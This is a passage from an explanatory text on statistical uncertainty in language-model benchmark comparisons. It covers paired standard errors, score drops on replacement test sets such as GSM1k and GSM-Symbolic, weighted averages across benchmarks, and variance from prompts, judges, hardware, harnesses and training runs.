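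Wang's data on CRUXEval show the same trade-off. The total standard error hardly changed with temperature, but in comparisons between models, answer variance dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question variance at 0.2. With one answer per question, lowering the temperature therefore didn't make the comparisons more precise, and it left less noise for repeated answers to remove.

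## Carrying the uncertainty through to gaps across several test sets

Suppose the benchmark's makers publish 400 new questions of the same kind, because models may have seen the old ones during training. A scores 76.0% on the new questions and B scores 70.0%, so A has dropped by 6.0 points and B by 9.0. We want to know whether chance could explain A's drop, and whether it could explain why B dropped 3.0 points more than A. To keep the arithmetic short, we again treat the questions within each test as unrelated, with no shared passages.

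### The rule for a weighted sum

Both questions concern a sum of accuracies, each multiplied by a weight. In a drop, the old accuracy has weight +1 and the new one −1. In the average of two benchmarks, each has weight ½. To get the variance of the sum, square each weight, multiply it by the variance of that accuracy, and add the results. Then, for every pair of accuracies that are not independent, add twice the product of their weights and their covariance:

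Var(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) = w₁² Var(a₁) + w₂² Var(a₂) + … + 2w₁w₂ Cov(a₁, a₂) + …

The formula for the gap between two models is the case with weights +1 and −1.

Covariances matter when two scores share items or when their items come from the same source. MGSM, for example, translates problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, so a model that happens to suit those problems scores well on both. A positive covariance widens the interval for an average of the two scores, because the weights have the same sign, and narrows it for a difference, because the signs are opposite. Ignoring shared sources therefore makes the interval too narrow for an average and too wide for a drop from one test set to the other.

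### One model's drop from an old test to a new one

A's score has a variance of 1.48 squared points on the old test and 4.56 on the new one. No question appears in both tests, so the variances add. The standard error of the drop is √6.04, or 2.5 points, and the 95% interval is 1.2 to 10.8 points. Three quarters of the variance comes from the new test, so adding questions to the old test would hardly narrow the interval.

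The interval excludes zero, so the draw of questions alone probably doesn't explain A's drop, but it doesn't identify the cause. A well-known case from image recognition shows how much that matters. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure used to create the ImageNet test images, collected 10,000 new photographs, and tested dozens of existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model scored 82.9% on the 50,000 old images and 72.2% on the new ones. If the images are independent draws, the standard error of that drop is 0.5 points and the interval is 9.8 to 11.6 points.

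Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was sampling error on the new test. They ruled it out because even a 99.99% interval for 10,000 images extends at most 2 points each way. The second was that researchers had spent years tuning models to the old images. In that case the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The remaining explanation was that the old and new images came from different populations.

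Their own experiments showed how easily such a difference can arise. Crowd workers had judged whether each photograph showed the object in its label, and the share who said yes is the photograph's selection frequency. The main new test set was designed to match the selection frequencies of the old one, and accuracy on it was on average 11.8 points lower than on the old set. On a second set, limited to photographs that at least 70% of workers had accepted, accuracy was 3.2 points lower. On a third, made up of the most widely accepted photographs, it was 2.1 points higher. All three sets came from the same pool of photographs and had correct labels.

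A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the main set did not match the old one. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The pool of new candidates contained more doubtful photographs than ImageNet did, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be an overestimate for a new candidate than for an ImageNet photograph. With 40 workers per photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop.

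So chance still did not explain the drop, but about two thirds of it came from how the researchers had chosen the images. The original margin of 1.0 point could not cover that error because it measures only how much the result would vary between random draws made with the same biased procedure. A's interval of 1.2 to 10.8 has the same limitation if the 400 new questions are slightly harder than the old ones.

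### Whether one model fell further than another

B's drop exceeds A's by 3.0 points. If we treat all four accuracies as independent, the variances are 1.48 and 4.56 for A and 1.66 and 5.25 for B. They sum to 12.9, which gives a standard error of 3.6 points and an interval of −4.1 to +10.1.

But both models answered the same questions on each test, so we can do better by using a paired standard error for each gap. The difference between the drops equals the gap between the models on the new test minus their gap on the old one, 6.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 points. Suppose that on the new test only A is right on 52 questions and only B is right on 28. The standard error of the new gap is then √(80 − 24²/400)/400, or 2.2 points. The standard error of the old gap was 1.2 points. The difference between the drops therefore has a standard error of √(2.2² + 1.2²) = 2.5 points and an interval of −2.0 to +8.0.

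Pairing shortens the interval for the change in A's lead by 30%, but the interval still includes zero. There is therefore no good evidence that the lead has grown, although it is statistically significant on both tests (its interval on the new test is +1.7 to +10.3).

It is a common mistake to test each drop separately and conclude that the models differ if one drop is significant and the other is not. Results on GSM8K illustrate the problem. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, suspected that GSM8K questions had leaked into training data. They commissioned about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k, and compared how models scored on these and on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. The table shows three of the models, with intervals that treat the two tests as independent.

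| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math-7B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 10.1 | 6.2 to 14.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.9% | 49.5% | 7.4 | 3.5 to 11.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.8% | 51.6% | 2.2 | −1.7 to 6.1 |

Phi-2's drop is clearly significant and Llama-2-70B's is not, but the unpaired interval for the 5.2-point difference between their drops, −0.3 to +10.7, includes zero. That interval assumes that the two tests are independent, which is reasonable because different people wrote the questions. It also assumes that the models' scores on each test are independent, which is not reasonable because both models answered the same questions. If the paired standard error on each test is about as large as that of one model's score, as Wang found for typical pairs, the interval shrinks to about +1.3 to +9.1. The item-level results would show whether the paired interval does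 exclude zero. For Xwin-Math-7B and Llama-2-70B, even the unpaired interval, +2.4 to +13.4, excludes zero.

These differences are better evidence of leakage than any single drop. If the new problems were simply harder, Llama-2-70B's accuracy should have dropped too. Zhang and colleagues similarly concluded from the full set of models that some families, such as Mistral and Phi, were overfit to GSM8K, while others showed little or no sign of overfitting.

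Zhang and colleagues also checked whether people could tell the two tests apart. Annotators saw four GSM8K questions and one new one, and picked out the new one in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, when guessing would give 20%. The interval for that share is 19.5% to 24.2%, so the result is compatible with guessing. It is weaker evidence that the tests are equally difficult, since people could easily overlook a difference in difficulty that lowers a model's score by two or three points.

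### When points and odds disagree

Which model fell further can also depend on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of odds. From the old test to the new one, A's odds of a right answer fall from 4.56 to 3.17, a factor of 1.44, and B's fall from 3.76 to 2.33, a factor of 1.61. Here B falls further on both measures.

On ImageNet, AlexNet fell significantly further than the best model when the drop is measured in points, but significantly less when it is measured in odds. The best model fell by 10.7 points, while AlexNet, a model from 2012, fell by 12.5, from 56.5% to 44.0%. AlexNet therefore lost 1.8 points more, with an unpaired interval of 0.4 to 3.2. But the best model's odds shrank by a factor of 1.87 and AlexNet's by 1.65, so the best model's factor was 13% larger, with an interval of 6% to 21%.

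Pairing would probably strengthen both findings. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, counted how often the less accurate model was right where the more accurate one was wrong, for every pair among 66 ImageNet models. This happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. They argue that this pattern explains why accuracies on the old and new test sets lie close to a straight line, provided the two sets are not too different.

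Either scale is valid, and points suit a user who wants to know how many more mistakes to expect. Anyone who claims that better models are more robust should justify the choice of scale, because the same proportional drop in the odds is a smaller drop in points when accuracy is near 100%. Halving the odds lowers accuracy from 98% to about 96%, but from 57% to about 40%. Recht and colleagues emphasized points in their main results, but they got a straighter line on the probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a position on a normal distribution. On that scale, too, the best model fell further than AlexNet. If points and odds lead to different conclusions, a report should give both.

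### Why variants of old questions are not an independent test

Researchers can change the names and numbers in old problems instead of writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each, giving 50 test sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, found that most scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and concluded that language models do not perform formal reasoning. The models are small or old by current standards, so the study is now mainly of interest for its statistics.

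*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on the ICLR conference blog, reanalysed the published totals. It computed Wilson intervals for the scores on the 100 originals and used Fisher's exact test to compare originals with variants. At the 5% level, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference.

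Two of those four results probably come from a copying error in the original table, which lists the same variant score, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version. Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version also share a score, 74.6%. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Gemma-7b scored 47.7% on the variants and Llama-3-8B scored 47.4%, so Gemma-7b's apparent collapse and Llama-3-8B's apparent improvement both disappeared.

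The binomial tests also assume two kinds of independence that the design rules out. The first is between variants, because the 50 versions of each problem form a cluster. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B averaged 74.6% over the 50 sets, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points between sets. If each set had contained 100 unrelated questions, the standard deviation would have been 4.4 points. It is smaller because every set uses the same 100 templates, so the spread reflects the changed names and numbers but not the choice of templates. The choice of templates accounts for the other 54% of the variance expected with unrelated questions, and this share is also the correlation between two variants of one template. With 50 variants per template, the design effect is about 28, so the 5,000 questions give about as much information about accuracy on math problems in general as 180 unrelated ones.

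The second kind of dependence is between the originals and the variants, and it reduces the uncertainty in the drop. Each original has the same underlying problem as its 50 variants, so a hard template lowers both scores and has little effect on the drop. If changing the names and numbers made no difference, the 100 originals would be a 51st set. The difference between their score and the average of the other 50 would then have a standard error of s√(1 + 1/50), where s is the standard deviation between sets.

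Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 48.0% on the originals and 41.1% on the variants, with s = 3.4 points. The unpaired binomial interval for the 6.9-point drop is −3.0 to +16.8, but the interval based on s is +0.2 to +13.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues were therefore right to compare the drop with the spread between sets. However, they were wrong to treat a difference of one standard deviation as noteworthy, since chance alone produces one that large about a third of the time.

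They also pointed out that most of the 25 models scored higher on the originals. This is weaker evidence than 25 independent results would be, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happen to contain convenient numbers, the drop is too large for every model, so the drops have positive covariance. The ICLR post tried to test the overall trend with two sets of seven less closely related models, and obtained p-values of 4.7% and 7.8%. Choosing less closely related models does not remove the dependence from shared questions, so these p-values probably overstate the evidence, which is already weak.

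Długosz and colleagues accounted for the templates properly. They reran 20 of the models and fitted a logistic regression that gave each template its own baseline difficulty. For the intervals, they resampled whole templates 2,000 times per model. Eight models did significantly worse on the variants, but only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant after a correction for testing 20 models. Mistral-7B-v0.1 fell by 5.0 points this time, which was not significant.

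Their results contain another example of the misleading shortcut. Llama-3-8B fell by 7.6 points with a p-value of 2.6%, and its instruction-tuned version fell by 7.1 points with a p-value of 7.8%. Only the first drop counts as significant, although the two differ by half a point.

The regression gives odds ratios for a fixed template, which can differ from those calculated from overall accuracies. For Phi-2, the regression gives 0.23 and the overall accuracies give 0.44. Both are correct, because averaging over easy and hard templates pulls an odds ratio toward 1. But applying 0.23 to Phi-2's overall accuracy of 60% would wrongly predict 26% on the variants, where it actually scored 39.7%.

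Even a significant drop does not show that a model had memorized the originals, because the variants and the originals are not equally difficult. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, a child has between 100 and 500 toys, while the original question has 62, so the template can never produce it. The ICLR post estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower the accuracy of the small model Phi-3.5-mini by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone, close to its overall drop of 5.9, but would lower that of the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B by less than one point.

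Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants tend to contain larger numbers across the whole dataset. When they added the size of the numbers to the regression, four of the eight significant drops were no longer significant. That fits the arithmetic explanation but doesn't prove it, since adding a variable can also make an estimate less precise. Of the original claims, the drop for Phi-2 is secure and a general decline is plausible, but these data don't show that the models cannot reason.

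### Averages over several benchmarks

Developers often summarize a model by its average score over several benchmarks. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) recommends carrying each task's uncertainty into such averages. The result can be surprising when the benchmarks differ in size.

If a model scores 85% on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 items, and HumanEval, which has 164 items, the standard errors are 0.3 and 2.8 points. The equally weighted average has a standard error of √(0.3² + 2.8²)/2 = 1.4 points. This is almost five times the standard error of the MMLU score alone, and nearly 99% of the average's variance comes from HumanEval.

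Weighting each test by its number of items lowers the standard error to 0.3 points. But MMLU then gets 86 times the weight of HumanEval, so the average hardly measures programming. Equal weighting covers both abilities, but its estimate is much less precise.

Wang proposes combining the gap's z-scores on the separate benchmarks instead, preferably the paired ones. The combined score is

z = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …) / √(w₁² + w₂² + …),

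with the usual cutoff of ±1.96. The weights can express how much each benchmark matters to the analyst. Wang suggests equal weights as a baseline, and gives the square root of the number of items as the choice that treats all questions alike.

Each z-score is a gap divided by its standard error, so equal weights in this formula give a point of difference more influence on tests with smaller standard errors. In the MMLU and HumanEval example, a point on MMLU counts about nine times as much as a point on HumanEval. A plain average would count them equally, while item weighting would count the MMLU point 86 times as much. The formula seems a reasonable compromise for detecting a difference, but the resulting z-score doesn't give the size of the difference in points.

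Galleon and Dreadnought, two models Miller invented, show how much the choice can matter. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH (5,000 items, paired standard error 0.7) but trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval (164 items, standard error 2.1) and by 2.7 points on MGSM (2,500 items, standard error 1.7).

| Method | Galleon's combined lead | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each test | −1.1 points (−2.9 to +0.7) | −1.18 |
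| Equal weight for each item | +0.7 points (−0.7 to +2.1) | +0.95 |
| Combined z, equal weights | not in points | +0.29 |
| Combined z, square root of items | not in points | +1.76 |

Which model comes out ahead depends on the method, though none of the results is significant. The two methods that weight by items give different results because MGSM's items are clustered, which makes its standard error large for a test of its length.

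Wang advises checking that the separate z-scores are consistent before combining them, and here that check is more informative than any of the averages. Galleon's lead on MATH exceeds its lead on MGSM by 5.2 points, with a standard error of √(0.7² + 1.7²) = 1.8 and an interval of 1.6 to 8.8. The two models are good at different things, which a single average doesn't show.

All these calculations also assume a fixed list of benchmarks. If the average is supposed to represent ability in general, the choice of benchmarks is a further source of variation. An analyst could estimate it by treating the three gaps as a random sample and using Student's t distribution. The interval for the equal-weight average then becomes −8.9 to +6.7 points, which is too wide to be useful.

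The standard error that software reports does not always match the weights used for the score. When lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, combines subtasks into one group score, it weights each subtask by its number of items by default, but users can choose equal weights. For the standard error, the 0.4 releases average the subtasks' item-level variances, weighting each by its number of items minus one, and divide by the total number of items. With the default weights, this agrees almost exactly with the rule for a weighted sum if the items are independent.

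The same releases also use that formula when the user has chosen equal weights, which is wrong. For the MMLU and HumanEval average, it would give a standard error of 0.3 points instead of 1.4. Anyone who reports an equal-weight average should calculate the error separately, by squaring the subtasks' standard errors, adding them, taking the square root and dividing by the number of subtasks. Inspect's grouping function, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics*, can also compute an overall value either across all samples or across groups, so a report should name the option used. For a gap between two models, the group-level errors from either program are not enough, because the paired calculation needs both models' results on every item.

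## Uncertainty from prompts, graders and computing setup

A and B answered all 1,000 questions under one prompt, the instructions that accompany each question. The evaluator could have worded it in many other ways that are just as reasonable. Suppose the true gap between A and B varies across those wordings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The paired standard error of 1.22 points reflects the choice of questions and the randomness in the answers, but not the choice of prompt. These errors are independent, so their variances add:

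SE_gap = √( 1.22² + 1.5² ) = 1.93 points.

The 95% interval was +0.6 to +5.4 points and is now −0.8 to +6.8, so A's lead is no longer statistically significant.

The interval also holds the parser and grader fixed. The parser is a program that extracts the final answer from the model's text, and the grader, often another language model, decides whether that answer is right. If the models work as agents, the interval also holds fixed the harness, which passes their commands to a computer and returns the results, and the time and memory limits that the evaluator sets.

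### Why adding questions lowers the coverage

Adding questions to a test narrows the interval around the gap under the one prompt the evaluator used, but it does not reduce the difference between that gap and the average over all reasonable prompts. On 1,000 questions, the uncorrected interval contains the average gap when the total error is below 1.96 × 1.22 = 2.4 points. The total error has a standard deviation of 1.93 points, so this happens in 78% of repetitions.

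| Questions | Paired standard error | Standard deviation of the total error | Coverage of the uncorrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.22 | 1.93 | 78% |
| 4,000 | 0.61 | 1.62 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 1.55 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 13% |

The same decline appears in real data. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three language-model judges scored each match under five prompts. Messing treated the average over all 15 judge-prompt combinations as the truth and computed ordinary confidence intervals from one combination at a time. The intervals' coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000.

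Whether the choice of prompt counts as a source of error depends on the claim, as with the choice of questions. A company that will always use this one prompt can treat it as fixed and keep the interval of +0.6 to +5.4. Someone who says A reads better than B, without mentioning a prompt, needs the wider interval. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its guidance on benchmark and generalized accuracy, advises evaluators to choose their statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions, which would require them to decide whether to treat the prompt as fixed.

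### Which effects cancel in a gap

If a strict grader rejects 3% of each model's correct answers, A loses 2.5 points and B loses 2.4, so the gap hardly changes. But if a parser rejects correct answers from B on 2% of the questions and rejects none of A's answers, A's lead grows by 2 points, no matter how many questions the test has.

The textbook chapter Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* expresses this distinction through generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that treats questions and graders as samples from larger pools. When the aim is to compare models, the error variance of one model's score, with n questions and R graders, is

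σ²(model × question)/n + σ²(model × grader)/R + σ²(rest)/(nR).

The model × question term measures how much better or worse a model does on particular questions than its overall ability and the questions' difficulty would predict. The model × grader term measures how much particular graders favor particular models. There is no term for a grader's general leniency, because it shifts all models' scores equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The gap between two models has twice this variance. If we replace graders with prompts, the 1.5 points in our example correspond to 1.06 points for each model.

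In some tests, most of a judge's effect cancels when models are compared. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of how well models adapt to individual users, rescored the answers of 11 models with a different judge. Absolute scores on answerable questions changed more than the ranking on its main accuracy measure. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found a larger effect in 15 cases where one model was expected to rank above another. Its principal judge reproduced the expected order in 12 cases, but only 8 held under every judge that evaluated them.

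*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared judges on three datasets and found that a different one was best on each. Successive releases of the MiniMax model also did not reliably improve as judges, so replacing a judge with its newer version changes the measurement without necessarily making it more accurate.

### Messing's variance model

Messing writes each result as an overall average plus separate effects for the item, the prompt, the temperature and the judge, plus effects of particular combinations, plus a remainder. A test in which every item meets every prompt and every judge lets the analyst estimate the variance of each part. The analyst can then project the variance of the average for any design. With n items, V prompts and M judges, and without the smaller terms, it is

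σ²(item)/n + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × judge)/(nM) + …

As n grows, the variance falls toward σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(judge)/M. Messing's estimates of the variance components differ a good deal across several applications.

The safety application used 141 responses that four models had given to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges labeled each response safe or unsafe under five judge prompts and three temperatures, eight times each, which took 50,760 calls and cost about $12. Combinations of item and judge accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording for about 4%. The judges mostly agreed on the overall share of safe responses, but not on which borderline ones were safe. The effect of this disagreement shrinks with more items, and Messing projects that doubling the number of items would cut the variance by 39%. Using a single judge would more than double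 the variance. The ordinary standard error was 43% too small, and the ordinary interval's coverage was 80%, compared with 93% for the corrected interval. The shares of variance depend on the scale, and the 44% becomes 87% on the log-odds scale.

In the ideology application, judges gave ratings from 1 to 5, and the ordinary interval's coverage was only 49%. Some judges gave higher ratings overall than others, and this accounted for 73% of the variance that a developer could exploit by choosing the setup. Adding items doesn't reduce this part of the variance, but if the same judge rated both models' outputs, much of it would cancel when one model's score was subtracted from the other's.

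Both applications are therefore more informative about single averages than about gaps. Messing acknowledges that the decomposition does not capture interactions between the tested model and the judge, which can distort a comparison. The low coverage is a good reason to measure these interactions, but the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a gap.

MMLU needs no judge, because it has an answer key. Items accounted for 43% of the variance there and prompt wording for 0.5%. Ordinary intervals had 91% to 93% coverage on samples of up to 200 items, so the omission did much less harm. (Messing also reports that the ordinary standard error on MMLU was 57% too small, but that comparison counts the choice of tested model as a source of error, which makes no sense for two named models.)

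Even so, the prompt's 0.5% matters more than it seems to, because it is a share of the variance of one answer. Averaging over 200 items reduces the items' contribution from 43% of that variance to 0.2%, but leaves the prompt's at 0.5%. For a model with 80% accuracy, whose individual answers have a variance of 0.16, the prompt's contribution is a standard deviation of roughly 2.8 percentage points. How much of this remains in the accuracy gap between two models depends on whether the same prompts suit both.

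The estimate also depends on which prompts the analyst includes. In a revised version of the paper, Messing excluded one of five MMLU prompts because it did not ask for a letter as the answer, and many responses ended before giving one. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the final score's variance to 70%. A prompt with this defect is not one of the "equally reasonable" ones, and the analyst should repair it.

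### Small changes to the prompt

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the questions of eight benchmarks without changing their meaning. The changes included adding typos, padding the prompts with spaces or quotation marks, adding irrelevant context and paraphrasing the questions. The table shows how many points two commercial models lost on average across six multiple-choice benchmarks.

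| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Effect on GPT-5 relative to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | −2.8 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | +1.1 |
| Added context | 1.6 | 4.8 | −3.2 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.3 |

Word-level changes lowered both models' accuracy the most, but more than two thirds of that loss cancels out in the gap. Paraphrasing moved the gap most because it barely affected Claude. These differences are approximate, because each figure is the model's largest drop within that group of changes, and the worst change may differ between the models. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, though reasoning may not reduce these losses much. When Claude reasoned before answering, its average loss from the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

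Among six open-weight models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between nearly equal models, so most comparisons may still be reliable.

Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt. This can be consistent with Messing's 0.5%, because they measured how often the same question flips between right and wrong. Flips in opposite directions cancel in the average, so only the imbalance between them changes the score. They also ran each version of the prompt only once, so some of the flips come from ordinary randomness in the answers, which is why they call their estimate an upper bound.

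The drops in accuracy that typos cause show how a model copes with careless users. Adding their spread to the standard error of a test with clean prompts would be a mistake, because prompts with typos are not a random sample of the prompts an evaluator might have written.

### Rounding errors and hosting

Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the type and number of processors and on how many questions the computer handles at once. When two candidate words are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model writes, even at temperature zero, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

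In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 hardware configurations, using the common 16-bit number format BF16. One reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across configurations of 9.2 points on the 30 problems of AIME'24, but 1.0 point on the 500 problems of MATH500. With random sampling and 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was 0.4 points.

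This pattern suggests that rounding acts like another source of randomness in the answers. It can help or hurt either model on any question, and its effect shrinks with more questions or more answers. A standard error computed from item-level results already includes most of this randomness. The main risk is treating one run at temperature zero as exact.

The 32-bit format FP32 nearly eliminated the variation, but it doubles memory use and running time. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents software that produces identical results on different types of processor. Such tools make a run repeatable, which helps with finding errors, but the repeatable answer is still only one of those the model could have given.

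A difference between hosting services doesn't average out in the same way. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 100 questions 90 times through each of two services. It averaged 83.3% on Microsoft's and 84.0% on OpenAI's, a statistically significant difference. An effect of 0.7 points rarely matters, but it shifts the measured gap if A and B run on different services.

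### Memory, time limits and harnesses

The computing setup matters more for agents, because it determines which strategies work. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent solves tasks by typing commands. The model ran under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended memory and processing power to no limit. Its success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under strict enforcement. Raising the resources to three times the recommended level reduced crashes but hardly changed the score, since most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that level let the agent solve tasks it could not have solved with less. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 percentage points.

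These limits affect some models more than others. On one statistical task, some models start by installing a large set of data-analysis tools and run out of memory under a tight limit, while others implement the mathematics themselves and succeed. The effect had the same direction in every Claude model Anthropic tested, but its size varied. Identical limits for A and B therefore still favor whichever model uses fewer resources.

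Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's calibration method for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. The leading models now rarely run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

Harnesses can matter even more. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six harnesses. After adjusting for each model's general ability and each harness's general effect, a model's score still varied across harnesses with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If harnesses affect two models independently, the gap between the models has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.5 = 4.9 points. With only one harness, this variation gives a 95% interval of ±9.7 points, before counting any uncertainty from the tasks.

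The leaderboard's own intervals include only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. They separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models, while Messing's corrected intervals overlap for every pair. Two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, but the corrected intervals extend 9.7 points on each side, so a better test would probably not separate the neighbors either. This result applies to claims about models in general. A team that has already chosen a harness can compare the models under it and leave out the variance between harnesses.

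### Measuring the error and reducing it

The first remedy is to give both models the same tasks, prompt, parser, grader, harness and limits. Even the tasks can differ. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties, according to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set. Anthropic suggests treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points in agentic coding with skepticism until the developers have documented and matched their configurations.

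The same settings can suit one model better than the other. An evaluator can estimate the size of this effect with a crossed pilot, in which both models answer the same questions under each of several prompts and, if judges do the grading, every judge scores every answer. Messing reports that a small pilot led to the same qualitative recommendations as a full run 4.5 times larger.

However, a small pilot may not be enough to estimate how much a gap varies across prompts. Suppose A and B answer the same 200 questions under five prompts, and half the variance of their paired differences comes from randomness in the answers. The five gaps would then have a standard deviation of 1.9 points even if the prompts made no difference. With 1,000 questions, it would be 0.9. The analyst has to subtract this variance from the variance of the observed gaps, so a prompt effect with a standard deviation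 of 1.5 points would be hard to detect with 200 questions. Five prompts also give an imprecise estimate. If the estimate is 1.5 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.3.

NIST demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which describe the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of effects and treat the questions as random draws. An evaluator can add prompts and judges in the same way. These models require more assumptions than simple averages, but evaluators can check some of them.

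Averaging over several prompts reduces the error. The table compares three ways to use 5,000 answers per model, under the same assumptions and with a measured gap of 3.0 points.

| Design | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 questions, all under one prompt | 1.60 | −0.1 to +6.1 |
| 1,000 questions, each under five prompts | 1.16 | +0.7 to +5.3 |
| 5,000 questions, 1,000 under each of five prompts | 0.86 | +1.3 to +4.7 |

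Dividing the questions among the prompts is best if there are enough questions. If there are only 1,000, repeating them with different prompts is better than repeating them with the same one, because it also reduces the error from the choice of prompt.

Averaging over judges works the same way, and in Messing's projections it helped more than any other single change when a judge did the grading. It can improve accuracy as well as precision. In a test of which country a text favored, individual combinations of prompt, judge and temperature agreed with the majority of nine human raters 76% of the time on average. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80%. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.

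Evaluators should also fix the settings before they see any results. Suppose A's developer tried ten prompts and reported the one with the largest lead. If the standard deviation of the lead across prompts is 1.5 points, the reported lead would be too large by about 1.54 × 1.5 = 2.3 points on average, where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. Averaging over prompts chosen in advance makes it much harder to inflate the lead this way.

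A memory limit, a time limit or a particular harness is part of what the test measures rather than a random draw, so a standard deviation over three arbitrary limits has no clear meaning. The evaluator can instead repeat the comparison under each plausible setting and report the range of gaps, with a paired interval for each. If A leads by 3.0 points with a ten-minute limit and by 0.5 points with no limit, readers need both numbers, because the average of 1.75 describes neither setting.

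## Uncertainty from training runs when the claim is about a method

Suppose a laboratory trained model A with a new method and model B with an old one. The claim that A is more accurate than B concerns only these two fixed models, and the paired interval of +0.6 to +5.4 points describes the uncertainty for the prompt and setup the laboratory used. If the laboratory instead claims that the new method is better, it is making a claim about all the models that either method could have produced, and it has tested only one from each.

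Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its parameters and the order of the training data. A number called the seed determines these choices, so training again with another seed gives a different model. Suppose that true accuracy, over the whole population of questions, varies between runs of each method with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The gap between two single runs then has a standard error of

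√( 1.22² + 1.2² + 1.2² ) = 2.09 points,

and the interval for the gap between the methods is −1.1 to +7.1. More questions would shrink only the first term. Even with unlimited questions, the interval would extend 3.3 points each way.

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates the two kinds of claim with two products. A company that makes an instrument for classifying blood cells builds the same classifier into every unit, so it wants the best classifier it can find. A company that sells email software whose junk filter learns from each user's mail needs the best learning algorithm, because every user ends up with a different classifier. People choosing between two released language models are in the first company's position, and researchers choosing a training recipe are in the second's.

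### Several runs per method

Averaging over several runs divides the training variance by the number of runs. In the table, the gap stays at 3.0 points and the paired standard error stays at 1.22.

| Runs of each method | Standard error | Interval with multiplier 1.96 | Interval with t multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | −1.1 to +7.1 | impossible |
| 2 | 1.71 | −0.4 to +6.4 | −0.9 to +6.9 |
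| 3 | 1.57 | −0.1 to +6.1 | −0.2 to +6.2 |
| 5 | 1.44 | +0.2 to +5.8 | +0.1 to +5.9 |
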